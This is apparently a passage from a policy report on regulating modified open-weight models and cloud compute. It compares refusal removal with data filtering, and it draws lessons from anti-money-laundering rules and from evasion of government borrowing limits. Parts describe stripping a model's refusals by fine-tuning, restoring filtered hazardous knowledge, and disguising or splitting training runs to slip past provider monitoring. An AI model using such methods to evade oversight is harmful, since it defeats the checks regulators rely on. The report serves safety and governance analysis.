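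This explains much of the difference between the studies. Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing, and they acknowledge that they didn't test models that lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models have particular knowledge. Their method may do little for behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as insulting people or trying to comply with a harmful request, since earlier attempts to filter toxic text didn't reliably make models safer. It probably also suits biology better than hacking, because good hackers and good programmers need many of the same skills.

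Removing only part of the training data on a topic seems to achieve little. OpenAI had cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had received the full amount. With refusals removed, the two performed about equally well on biology. The comparison is weak because the models differed in other ways too, but it suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all of the material on a topic.

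Even the strong result in *Deep Ignorance* is small when expressed as compute. Since the model stays the same size, the share of compute is again the ratio of the tokens:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.06%.

The EU's one-third threshold would be about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as the researchers used. Their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens isn't much. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the main obstacle. Their harmless stand-in for dangerous material came from an earlier project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A terrorist group might have enough chips but lack the biologists needed to assemble the data. Compute therefore doesn't measure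 the main difficulty, and a regulator would learn more by asking what data a modifier used than how many operations it performed.

A modifier can also make up for a model's missing knowledge without training it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a document containing the answer, and a modifier could do the same by giving the model a search tool. A second defence blocked this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood documents combined with fine-tuning. However, the researchers point out that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could use it without the model.

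### How durable is the ignorance?

More precise filtering seems to work better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so the harmless parts of a long article could stay in the training data even if one paragraph was dangerous. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

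They report the damage as roughly the reverse of a compute-equivalent gain. Their largest model filtered word by word predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30. The model filtered word by word scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did almost as well as an unfiltered model on biology. It was also easier to teach to decline medical questions, which answers the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse it.

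Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they caught up with a model trained on unfiltered data. The largest model whose training data had been filtered word by word needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning", training meant to erase knowledge.

Besides filtering data, a developer can train a model against unwanted knowledge during pre-training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with training that made the model worse at medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up as one trained only on filtered data.

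Even 20 times the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* would be about 6 billion, or 1.1% of the original training. A modifier could train on that many tokens and still be at about a thirtieth of the EU's line.

Other recent work is less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models trained on protein sequences instead of text. When developers left out data on viruses, the models lost ability, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored it almost completely. The compute needed to restore it grew with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. Both can be true, since the original training grows too. If this share also falls for frontier models, a threshold set at a fixed share of the original compute will become less useful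 as models grow.

Researchers also disagree about why the *Deep Ignorance* models were so resistant. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) changed some of the weights in the published models without changing the models' answers. This altered which model was slowest to recover, although nobody had removed any more data. Some of the resistance may therefore come from how the weights are arranged, which an attacker might be able to change. The criticism applies to particular fine-tuning runs and doesn't show that filtering is useless, but it does mean that a developer shouldn't claim a model is safe merely because its training data contained nothing dangerous.

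All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, and most of the experiments use harmless substitutes for the knowledge that worries governments. There is fairly good evidence that filtering makes knowledge much harder to restore than refusals do, but it is still unknown how many tokens it would take to restore that knowledge in a frontier model.

### Testing the modified model instead

A law could instead require a test of what the modified model can do, one of the duties Williams and colleagues consider. In principle, a test can detect that a model has gained an ability, stopped refusing certain requests or been given a search tool, regardless of the resources used to make the change.

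The test has to measure ability and refusal separately. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Someone who tested only the released version might have concluded that it lacked the knowledge. Someone who measured only refusals could make the opposite mistake and overestimate a model's ability. When Hossain and colleagues modified one model without limiting the damage to its general abilities, its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. It no longer refused harmful questions, but it probably could no longer answer them well.

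Poor tests also give misleading scores. Choosing the longest of the four answers was right for 46% of the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues started with, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers had to remove the easily guessed questions before they could measure what a model knew. Some of OpenAI's scores had margins of error of several percentage points, enough to put a model on either side of a legal limit by chance. A test also shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and someone with a better technique may get more.

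Cost is the most serious objection to requiring such a test. OpenAI's worst-case test required specialists, private data and a budget that few modifiers have. If every company that fine-tuned a model had to repeat the test, the small ones would stop fine-tuning. A modifier can also run the test only after changing the model, whereas it can estimate the compute it will use in advance.

The original developer could do the expensive worst-case test before release. If the result was acceptable, as OpenAI judged it to be for gpt-oss, regulators could leave alone people who make small changes. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer" much like the safety margin in the EU's Code. Later discoveries could still use up the buffer, so the developer would need to repeat the test from time to time.

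Modifiers would have to run only a short standard test, comparing the model's refusals and a few risky abilities before and after the change. Hossain and colleagues have published software for this that anyone can use. A company that adapted a model for network engineers would find out that its training had weakened the refusals, and could repair them before release. This requirement would address the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues found.

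A compute threshold would still be useful for large modifications. If a modifier does as much training as Cursor did, the original developer's test is no longer a good guide to the modified model, and the modifier should do a full test. A threshold of a third of the original compute is probably too high. Wallace and colleagues covered changes costing a few million dollars, so the rules might require a full test from anyone who spends more than the original developer's test covered. That amount would vary by model, and developers would have to publish it.

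None of these tests would stop a person who means harm. A cloud provider probably wouldn't notice that person either, because a job like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used two chips for less than a day, would look like thousands of others.

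## Whether a provider can know its customers and their work

The proposals to bind cloud providers target customers much larger than someone with two chips, and they assume that a provider can find out who a customer is and what it is computing. A provider may know one without the other. It may recognize a well-known company without knowing that the company is secretly training a model, or know that a customer is running weather forecasts without knowing that the customer is a front company.

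Engineers have begun to measure how well an outsider can tell training from other work. The best evidence on whether a provider can identify its customers comes from banks, which have had to check their customers for decades.

### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed some of their staff. They found that providers already collect most of what a regulator would want to know about a large job.

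| Information | Does the provider collect it? | Can the tenant falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
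| Code, training data, settings | No | The provider doesn't see it |

The billing records are the most useful, because they put an upper limit on what a tenant can have done. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a tenant rents 1,000 of them for 30 days (about 2.6 × 10^6 seconds), it can perform at most

1,000 × 10^15 × (2.6 × 10^6) = 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The provider can therefore rule out that the tenant trained a model with 10^25 FLOP at that precision, even without knowing whether the job was training at all. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, add that a tenant can run fake activity alongside a training run but can't reduce the number of operations the run needs.

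An independent estimate of training compute would be valuable to regulators. The forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* points out that current laws rely on developers' own reports of this figure, and proposes estimating it from physical measurements of the chips instead.

### Telling training from other work

An upper limit may be far too high, because a customer serving a popular chatbot can use as many chips as one training a model. A provider therefore also needs to know what kind of work it is hosting.

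Training differs physically from inference, the running of a finished model. In inference, the chips pass data forwards through the model. In training, they also work backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and then they update the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips go through these steps in sync. They compute at high power, drop to lower power while they exchange results, and start again, roughly once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm, because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

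Data-centre operators already have to plan for the difference in power use between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of language models in cloud data centres, which found that training's synchronised peaks left only about 3% of power capacity free for additional servers, while inference left about 21%.

Three studies tested whether such signals can reveal training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cable, so that an inspector wouldn't have to trust the operator's software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham,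 2026) examined what a meter on a whole building's power supply could detect.

| Study | Signal | Test conditions | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at a time; includes some disguised runs | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from everything else |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable, ten million readings a second | 930 five-second recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work |
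| Kimpson and colleagues | Building's power meter, at least two readings a second | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

Rahman and Tajdari's test is the closest to a cloud provider's situation, because the provider controls the machines and can usually trust their readings. The classifier did almost as well on chip models that weren't in its training data. It did much worse against the most sophisticated disguises, detecting only 43–87% of the training when the evader knew how the classifier worked and used a method new to it. Jobs that ran on several chips were much harder to disguise, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised ones. That is encouraging for large runs, although these jobs used only eight chips and a large run can use 10,000.

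A regulator would have more difficulty checking the provider itself. If Google trains a model in its own data centre, Google's software supplies the readings. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would then need hardware that the operator can't tamper with, which nobody has yet deployed for this purpose. A power probe or meter avoids this problem but needs physical access to the site.

The result for the building's meter is the least certain, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. Their method also detects a regular cycle of power use rather than training itself, so it flags other work with a similar cycle. Still, the idea is attractive because the equipment is simple and an inspector could install it in existing buildings. In small experiments, the only disguise that worked well against the meter required roughly two to four times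 as much compute for the same result.

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags if few customers are training models. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of the training jobs and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of the others. If a provider applied it once to 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, it would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 300, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

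The problem almost disappears if the provider checks only its largest customers. Among 50 very large jobs, it would expect at most one or two false alarms, and staff could telephone those customers. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar approach for large jobs, in which the tenant would state what it was doing, software would check the statement against the measurements, and the provider would investigate any mismatch. They warn that even a 5% error rate, which an earlier classifier achieved on research data, may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

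None of these studies shows that a provider can tell what a model is for, and the boundary between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that the two will become harder to separate as their designs converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model's attempts at a task are inference and the updates that follow are training. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, none of which was reinforcement learning. Cursor used it on a large scale for Composer 2, so this is an important gap in detecting those who modify models.

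### What encryption hides

Confidential computing could further reduce what a provider sees, because the chip keeps the tenant's code and data in a protected area that the provider's staff and software can't read. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre chips since the H100. It is a sensible precaution for a hospital that trains a model on patient records.

The provider normally doesn't inspect code and data, so losing access to them changes little. It still knows how many chips the tenant rents, for how long, and how much electricity they use. The protected mode may block some of the readings from inside the chip, which would leave a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's with less data, but a probe on the power cable would still work.

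Very precise probes also raise a privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals to reconstruct a model's structure and users' text. A slow meter on the whole building probably reveals much less about any one customer.

Encryption could also help a regulator. A protected chip can sign a statement about the software it has run, so a tenant could prove that it carried out a required safety test without showing anyone its model. Seferis and Fist, citing Heim and colleagues, estimate that building this more widely into chips and servers would take two to four years. Tenants would have little reason to use it unless the law required such proof. Even then, proof about one job wouldn't reveal other jobs the tenant was running elsewhere.

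### Dividing a run among several providers

Suppose the law requires a report on any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a tenant rents 10,000 H100s. The chips achieve 40% of their peak speed on average, which engineers call 40% utilisation. The run takes

10^26 / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days. If the tenant divides the work equally among three providers, each sees about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the threshold, and none of them has to report it. Egan and Heim foresaw that customers might break up large projects in this way to stay below a reporting threshold.

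The tenant could use the providers one after another, moving the partly trained model each time. It could also use all three at once and have the sites exchange updates over the internet. That used to be impractical for large models, because chips in the same training run normally exchange results after every step, but newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the machines used to train INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

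The amount of traffic alone would be weak evidence that a site was part of a larger training run. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, so a site that sent out a full copy every 38 minutes would send about 7.6 terabytes a day. A video service could easily send as much. However, an ordinary training run exchanges very little data with the outside world, so Seferis and Fist would treat a job as suspicious if it both looked like training and sent out data at regular intervals. Each site would probably still show the rhythm of training, because its own chips would be working in step, but the provider would struggle to find out where the rest of the run was.

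Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the sites need to communicate very little. The experiments they cite reduced communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers of eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters. Nobody knows whether this would work for frontier models. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic about detection, and argues that inspectors who found one site could use it to find the rest of the network. This may be right for an international agreement with inspectors, but a cloud provider can't search a competitor's data centre.

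Lawmakers could respond in three main ways.

| Rule | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Providers share records of large customers | Any of the three can add up the total | Competitors learn about each other's business |
| Providers report to one authority | The authority adds up the total | It needs reports from every country with large data centres |
| Each provider reports at a lower threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP | All three report the tenant | Many more harmless customers have to be reported |

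Seferis and Fist combine central reporting with a low threshold. For a rule at 10^26 FLOP, providers would start looking at jobs of 10^24 FLOP. They would report large jobs to a central body under a customer identifier instead of a legal name. Each provider's share in the example is 33 times the 10^24 threshold. To stay below that threshold, a customer would need at least 100 accounts, each using about 100 chips for 290 days.

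However, plenty of companies with no interest in frontier models spend enough on computing to reach the low threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, 100 chips for 290 days cost about $1.4 million. It would be reasonable to require only an automatic entry in the central record at this level, and to save the questions for customers whose combined total approached the real limit.

Seferis and Fist would also set a limit on computing speed, so that anyone who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. They reason that the frontier would have moved on by then. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each provider in the example could then flag its own part of the run, because the tenant would exceed the limit whether it used the three providers at once (about 3,300 chips each) or in turn (10,000 each). With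 more providers, each part could fall below the limit, and somebody would again have to add the parts up.

Central reporting seems the best of these options, since an authority can compare customers across cloud providers without showing one provider another's orders. But the authority can add up a customer's computing only if it can recognise which orders come from that customer. A customer that placed each order under a different company's name could evade the system without disguising any of its computing.

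### How banks identify their customers

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking rules, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite anti-money-laundering rules as one model for their global regime.

A bank has to identify the beneficial owners of its corporate customers. American rules generally use the same 25% ownership threshold as Egan and Heim's scheme, and the bank must also identify one person who runs the company. If five relatives own 20% each, none of them reaches the threshold, and the bank may learn only the manager's name.

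The bank also depends on documents that other people have prepared. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) posed as customers, some with obvious signs of corruption or terrorism, and wrote to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Of the replies, 48% included no request for proper identification and 22% included no request for any. The experiment is old and didn't test banks, but it suggests how easily someone could obtain three unrelated-looking companies to rent chips. Official registers may not help much either, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new federal register of owners.

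Banks also have to report suspicious activity to the authorities. An American bank generally has to file a suspicious-activity report if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal money or has no lawful purpose, and it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. The Treasury's financial intelligence unit, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

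Most of the reports that banks file on suspicious customers seem to prompt no direct follow-up. The Bank Policy Institute (2018), which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions in *Getting to Effectiveness* and found that investigators followed up a median of about 4% of their reports. That figure may understate the reports' value, because the institute wants lighter rules and a report may still be useful years later when an investigator searches for a name. But banks have a clear incentive to file too many, because they can be fined for missing a criminal and lose little by reporting an honest customer. Cloud providers with a similar duty would probably do the same.

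American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, without having to judge whether it is suspicious. Since 1986 it has been a crime to split a sum to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty to this in 2015 after withdrawing his own money in amounts below $10,000.

Lawmakers could create the same offence for computing. In the three-provider example, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the tenant had split the run to avoid the report, not that the model was dangerous. But the offence wouldn't help anyone notice the split. A bank adds up a customer's cash transactions over a day but can't normally see those at other banks, so banking already relies on one authority, FinCEN, to put the reports together.

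Under international standards, a large bank that processes payments for a smaller foreign bank has to satisfy itself that the smaller bank's checks on its customers are adequate, but it doesn't have to identify each of those customers itself. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have treated foreign resellers of computing power in much the same way.

Relying on a smaller bank's customer checks saves a large bank a great deal of work, but it fails if those checks are poor. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through Danske Bank's Estonian branch for customers from outside Estonia. Much of it was suspicious, and large international banks processed the branch's dollar payments. Export law may go further than banking rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Remote Access Security Act would let the US Bureau of Industry and Security require cloud companies to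 verify end users as well as buyers.

### What the banking checks achieve and cost

The best-known estimate of how much criminal money the authorities intercept comes from *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011). The UN office estimated that the authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. It put the total laundered in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of the world's economic output. If the 0.2% rate applied to that whole amount, the authorities would have intercepted $3.2 billion.

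Europol (2016) surveyed EU countries in *Does Crime Still Pay?* and found a somewhat higher figure. From 2010 to 2014, their authorities froze about 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds and finally confiscated about 1.1%.

Both estimates divide the fairly well-recorded amount that governments have seized by a very uncertain figure for criminals' income. Researchers have to estimate that income from studies of drug markets, fraud and other crimes. The UN office based its figure largely on a review of such studies.

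The cost of checking customers is also uncertain. A 2023 study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions put the worldwide cost of complying with rules on financial crime at about $206 billion a year, but that figure covers more than customer checks. The company extrapolated it from a survey of managers at financial firms, and sells products that help such firms comply.

The US Government Accountability Office (2020) examined the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules at 11 banks. In 2018, the direct cost was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. The sample is tiny, but the study is more careful than an industry survey, and it supports the complaint that such rules burden small firms most.

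In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Ronald Pol (2020) concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as governments recover. The cost comparison does not settle whether the rules are worthwhile, because their purpose is not to make a profit from seizures.

The comparison leaves out deterrence, however. If a drug dealer keeps cash in a cellar because he is afraid to open an account, the rules have hindered him, but no seizure appears in the statistics. The same is true when a bank turns a customer away, or when launderers charge more because their work has become riskier. Nobody has a good estimate of these effects. The records also help with investigations. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72% of staff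 said they had used banks' reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. On the other hand, police would have made some of the seizures without banks' help, so the figures may also overstate what the rules achieve.

For a limit on computing, deterrence matters more than recovery. A government mainly wants the provider to refuse an order to train a dangerous model, or the tenant not to place it, rather than to confiscate the model afterward. The low seizure rates are therefore weaker evidence against cloud checks than they first appear. *Global Shell Games* is more worrying because it suggests that a determined customer can often get past the initial check.

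Banks have also responded by dropping whole groups of customers, which regulators call de-risking. A bank may earn a few thousand dollars a year from a small money-transfer company and face a fine of millions if it overlooks a criminal, so closing the account is safer. Several British and American banks stopped serving companies that send money to Somalia, where many families depend on relatives abroad. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of banks that process payments for foreign banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018. Some of the decline had other causes, such as low profits. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits that work abroad also reported trouble with banking.

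Cloud companies could easily do the same. If a provider risked a large penalty over one hidden Chinese owner, it might refuse every start-up with a Chinese investor, or every university in a country it found difficult to check. Officials could reduce this danger by protecting providers that made a reasonable effort and by giving rejected customers a way to appeal. Licences from a public authority would also help.

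### Scarce clusters and plentiful money

Large computing clusters are easier to supervise than money in several ways. Dollars are interchangeable, and an electronic payment can cross several borders in a day. A launderer can choose from thousands of banks and needs only one that is careless. By contrast, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.

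A cluster is also hard to hide. The 10,000 H100s in the example would fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for a server of this kind during training, so the servers alone could draw about 10.5 megawatts. The job would last for months, so a provider would have time to investigate the customer and could stop the run before the model was finished. A bank often has only seconds to decide whether to allow a payment, and may never get the money back.

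Cloud providers would also have far fewer customers to check than banks do. They could commission a private investigation of the few companies that want to spend tens of millions of dollars on chips, which a bank can't do for every company that opens an account. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks reserve for high-risk customers, which can include intelligence reports on the owners.

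These advantages shrink as the threshold falls. The 1% fine-tune in the earlier examples needs only about 240 H100s for four weeks, and a tenant could rent those from many companies besides the largest providers. At that level, a cloud provider would face much the same difficulties as a bank, with many ordinary customers, little time for each and a high share of false alarms. Its mistakes could also be harder to correct than a bank's. A court can freeze a bank account, but a provider cannot shut off a model once the tenant has copied the finished weights to its own disk.

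## How subordinate governments have escaped borrowing limits

A customer that one bank turns away can try another, so it is hard to tell how much money laundering banking checks prevent and how much they only move elsewhere. The same question arises when a national government limits how much its states, provinces or cities may borrow. The evidence on borrowing is better, because governments publish accounts, lenders keep contracts, and some of the limits are more than a century old.

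### Why national governments limit local borrowing

Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to explain why state-owned factories in socialist economies kept losing money. Their managers knew the state would cover the losses. A body has a soft budget constraint if it can spend more than it has because it expects someone else to pay.

Plekhanov and Singh (2006) describe states and cities that collect too little tax, overspend or default, expecting the national government to make up the difference. Lenders then have less reason to ask whether a state or city can repay, because they treat the national government as a guarantor.

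The prospect of a rescue can make a bad project attractive. Imagine a province that could borrow $100 million for a stadium worth $70 million to its residents. If the province has to repay the loan itself, it shouldn't build the stadium. Now let *p* be the probability that the national government repays the loan instead, using taxes of which the province's residents pay 5%. Their expected cost, in millions, is

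100 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × *p* = 100 − 95*p*.

This falls below 70 once *p* is above about 32%, so a one-in-three chance of a rescue is enough for the province.

Plekhanov and Singh explain why a national government would find it hard to keep a promise never to rescue anyone, even though keeping it would avoid the problem. Refusing may be the best policy in the long run, but when a region runs out of money, a refusal may lead to a painful default or closed schools. Regions and their lenders can foresee that the government will probably give in.

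A central government can limit subordinate governments' borrowing so that they don't need a rescue. In *The Dilemma of Fiscal Federalism* (2002), the political scientist Jonathan Rodden compared countries and found that subordinate governments kept their budgets balanced over the long run either when the centre restricted their borrowing or when they had wide powers both to tax and to borrow. They ran large, persistent deficits when they depended on money from the centre but could borrow freely.

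Every borrowing limit has a perimeter, the set of bodies and activities it counts. Governments have often escaped a limit by borrowing through an off-budget vehicle, a company or authority outside the perimeter that borrows on their behalf.

### American states and their public authorities

In the early 1840s eight American states and the territory of Florida defaulted, and Congress declined to pay their debts. Many states then wrote limits on their legislatures' borrowing into their constitutions, though the federal government did not require it. Many also limited what their cities could borrow.

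Szakaly's thesis, *The Political Economy of State Government Debt*, describes the limits on state borrowing around 1990. They applied to guaranteed debt, which the state promises to repay by raising whatever taxes are necessary. Twenty-five states required a referendum before issuing such debt. About fifteen had a ceiling in dollars, typically below $1 million, a large sum when they adopted it. Others tied the ceiling to revenue or property values, required a supermajority in the legislature, or allowed guaranteed debt only for small deficits and extraordinary purposes.

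A state can avoid all of these limits by setting up a public authority. The authority borrows to build an airport, for example, and repays the lenders from landing fees. Because the state hasn't pledged its taxes, the debt doesn't count under the constitution. Some authorities instead build schools or offices and lease them to the state, which pays the rent out of taxes. Taxpayers then pay for the building much as they would if the state had borrowed the money itself.

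Pennsylvania's constitution limited municipal debt to 7% of the assessed value of local property. In 1935 the legislature passed the Municipal Authorities Act, which let municipalities create authorities exempt from the limit, and many soon did. Such laws led to lawsuits across the country. According to *Obligations of a State-Created Authority*, opponents often argued that an authority's debt was really the state's, and courts had to examine the authority's status to decide.

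New York State's Urban Development Corporation defaulted on about $100 million of short-term notes in February 1975. The state had no legal duty to pay, but it provided money to keep the corporation going.

### Did the authorities replace ordinary state debt?

Several studies appear to show that states escaped constitutional borrowing limits by shifting to other kinds of debt. Poterba and Rueben summarise four of them, including Bunch's 1991 study of public authorities. States with limits issued less guaranteed debt and relied more on authorities' bonds and other off-budget debt. According to *The Impact of Fiscal Constitutions*, von Hagen found no significant difference in debt per person between states with and without limits in 1991, as one would expect if borrowing had moved off budget rather than fallen.

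However, authorities can account for a larger share of a state's debt without borrowing more. Suppose that in each of two states, authorities owe $600 per person. One state also has $400 of guaranteed debt per person, while a strict limit keeps the other's guaranteed debt at zero. Authorities account for 60% of the debt in the first state and 100% in the second, yet the limit has reduced total debt by $400 per person without shifting any borrowing to authorities.

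Szakaly's thesis therefore compares the amounts of the two kinds of debt, using data from 1961 to 1990 on every state except Alaska, whose oil wealth made it too unusual to include. If states were replacing guaranteed debt with authorities' debt, states with little guaranteed debt should have had a lot of authorities' debt. But the two were almost unrelated in the early 1960s and then rose together, with their correlation peaking at 0.73 in 1985. In a regression that allowed for income, crime, the number of schoolchildren and federal aid, the substitution was almost negligible.

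The type of limit seemed to matter a great deal. After sorting the states into groups that didn't overlap, the thesis gives these averages, adjusted for inflation:

| Limit on guaranteed debt | Average guaranteed debt per person |
|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling in dollars | $5 |
| Referendum | $200 |
| All states in the comparison | $265 |
| Ceiling tied to revenue or property values | $387 |
| Supermajority in the legislature | $468 |

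The first figure is based on only four states, because most states with a dollar ceiling could exceed it by referendum and were therefore counted in the second group. Texas had a ceiling of $200,000, but its voters could amend the constitution each time the state wanted to issue bonds. Referendums seemed to hold debt down even though voters rarely reject bonds. Californians approved 42 of the 43 bond measures on the ballot between June 1982 and June 1990. Perhaps officials propose only the projects they expect to be popular.

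The figures don't prove that the limits caused the differences. Cautious voters may adopt strict limits and also elect politicians who borrow little. But most states had hardly changed their dollar ceilings in over a century, which makes this explanation less likely. A growing state may also borrow heavily in both ways, which would hide some substitution.

The published article that grew out of this research, *Constitutional Limitations on Borrowing* (Kiewiet and Szakaly, 1996), also found that bans and referendums go with less guaranteed debt, and that states don't generally use their own authorities to get round the limits. But it found that strict limits on a state led its local governments to borrow more. The thesis had found no clear sign of this. If the state can't borrow for a new school, for example, the city may do so instead. Kiewiet and Szakaly concluded that a constitutional limit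 on federal borrowing would reduce total government debt much less than its supporters expected.

The American limits therefore reduced the debt they covered and probably shifted part of it, more to cities than to the states' own authorities.

### China's financing vehicles

In China, a much larger share of local borrowing moved outside the limit. The 1994 Budget Law prohibited most local governments from running deficits or issuing bonds. A tax reform in the same year gave the central government a larger share of revenue, but cities and provinces still had to pay for most roads, housing and public services, which left them badly short of money.

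Chinese local governments got around borrowing limits by setting up companies known as local government financing vehicles. A city would give its vehicle some land, the vehicle would borrow from a bank and build a metro line, and the city would help to repay the loan, often by selling more land. The company legally owed the money, but lenders generally assumed that the city, and ultimately the central government, wouldn't let it fail. The vehicles grew rapidly after 2008, when the central government wanted a burst of construction to counter the global financial crisis.

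In 2014, Beijing allowed provinces to issue bonds within quotas, and local governments were supposed to stop borrowing through companies. Over the next few years, they replaced roughly 12 trillion yuan of older debt with official bonds. The bonds gave them a lawful way to borrow, but replacing the old debt also showed lenders that the state would back debts it had never formally guaranteed.

The vehicles kept borrowing after local governments were allowed to issue bonds, so the governments now had two channels for borrowing. In its *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the vehicles' debt at 47.2 trillion yuan in 2020, 66.3 trillion in 2024 and an estimated 71.4 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 51% of China's annual economic output (GDP) and about one and a half times the 2020 figure. Local governments' official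 debt more than doubled over the same period, from 25.7 to 54.8 trillion yuan.

How much China's government owes depends on the perimeter. The authorities and the IMF agree on the official debt for 2024 but not on what else to include:

| Debt in 2024, as a share of GDP | Chinese authorities | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| Official central and local debt | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Vehicles and other hidden debt | 7.8% | 49.1% |
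| Government investment and construction funds | Not counted | 7.0% |
| Total | 68.7% | 117.0% |

The Chinese figure for hidden debt includes only debts that local governments have explicitly backed. The IMF considers whether a vehicle behaves like a business or like part of the government, and counts all the interest-bearing debt of vehicles with listed bonds. The authorities reply that a company's operating debts aren't government debts, which is a fair objection for vehicles that run profitable services, such as some water companies. But when the IMF counts only about two-thirds of the vehicles' debt and leaves out the funds, the total is still 90% of GDP.

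Beijing's latest response is another exchange of hidden debt for official bonds, which the IMF puts at 10 trillion yuan over five years, starting in 2024. By the official count, hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 10.5 trillion a year later, and Caixin Global's *As China's Hidden Local Debts Shrink, a New Challenge Emerges* (2026) reports that the government is on course to eliminate it by mid-2027. Most of this debt hasn't been repaid, however. When a local government exchanges a financing vehicle's loan for its own bond, it usefully pays less interest and brings the debt into the official accounts, but it still owes the same amount.

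The vehicles also have debts that the authorities don't classify as hidden. Caixin Global puts these "operational" debts at 14.8 trillion yuan and considers them a tougher problem. The figure is far below the IMF's estimate for all vehicles, at least partly because the two are based on different lists of vehicles. Local governments are encouraging vehicles to leave the official list by becoming ordinary companies. A vehicle may leave if it has cleared its hidden debt, its main creditors agree, and it will no longer raise money for the government. By 2025 more than 71% of about 18,000 vehicles had been reclassified.

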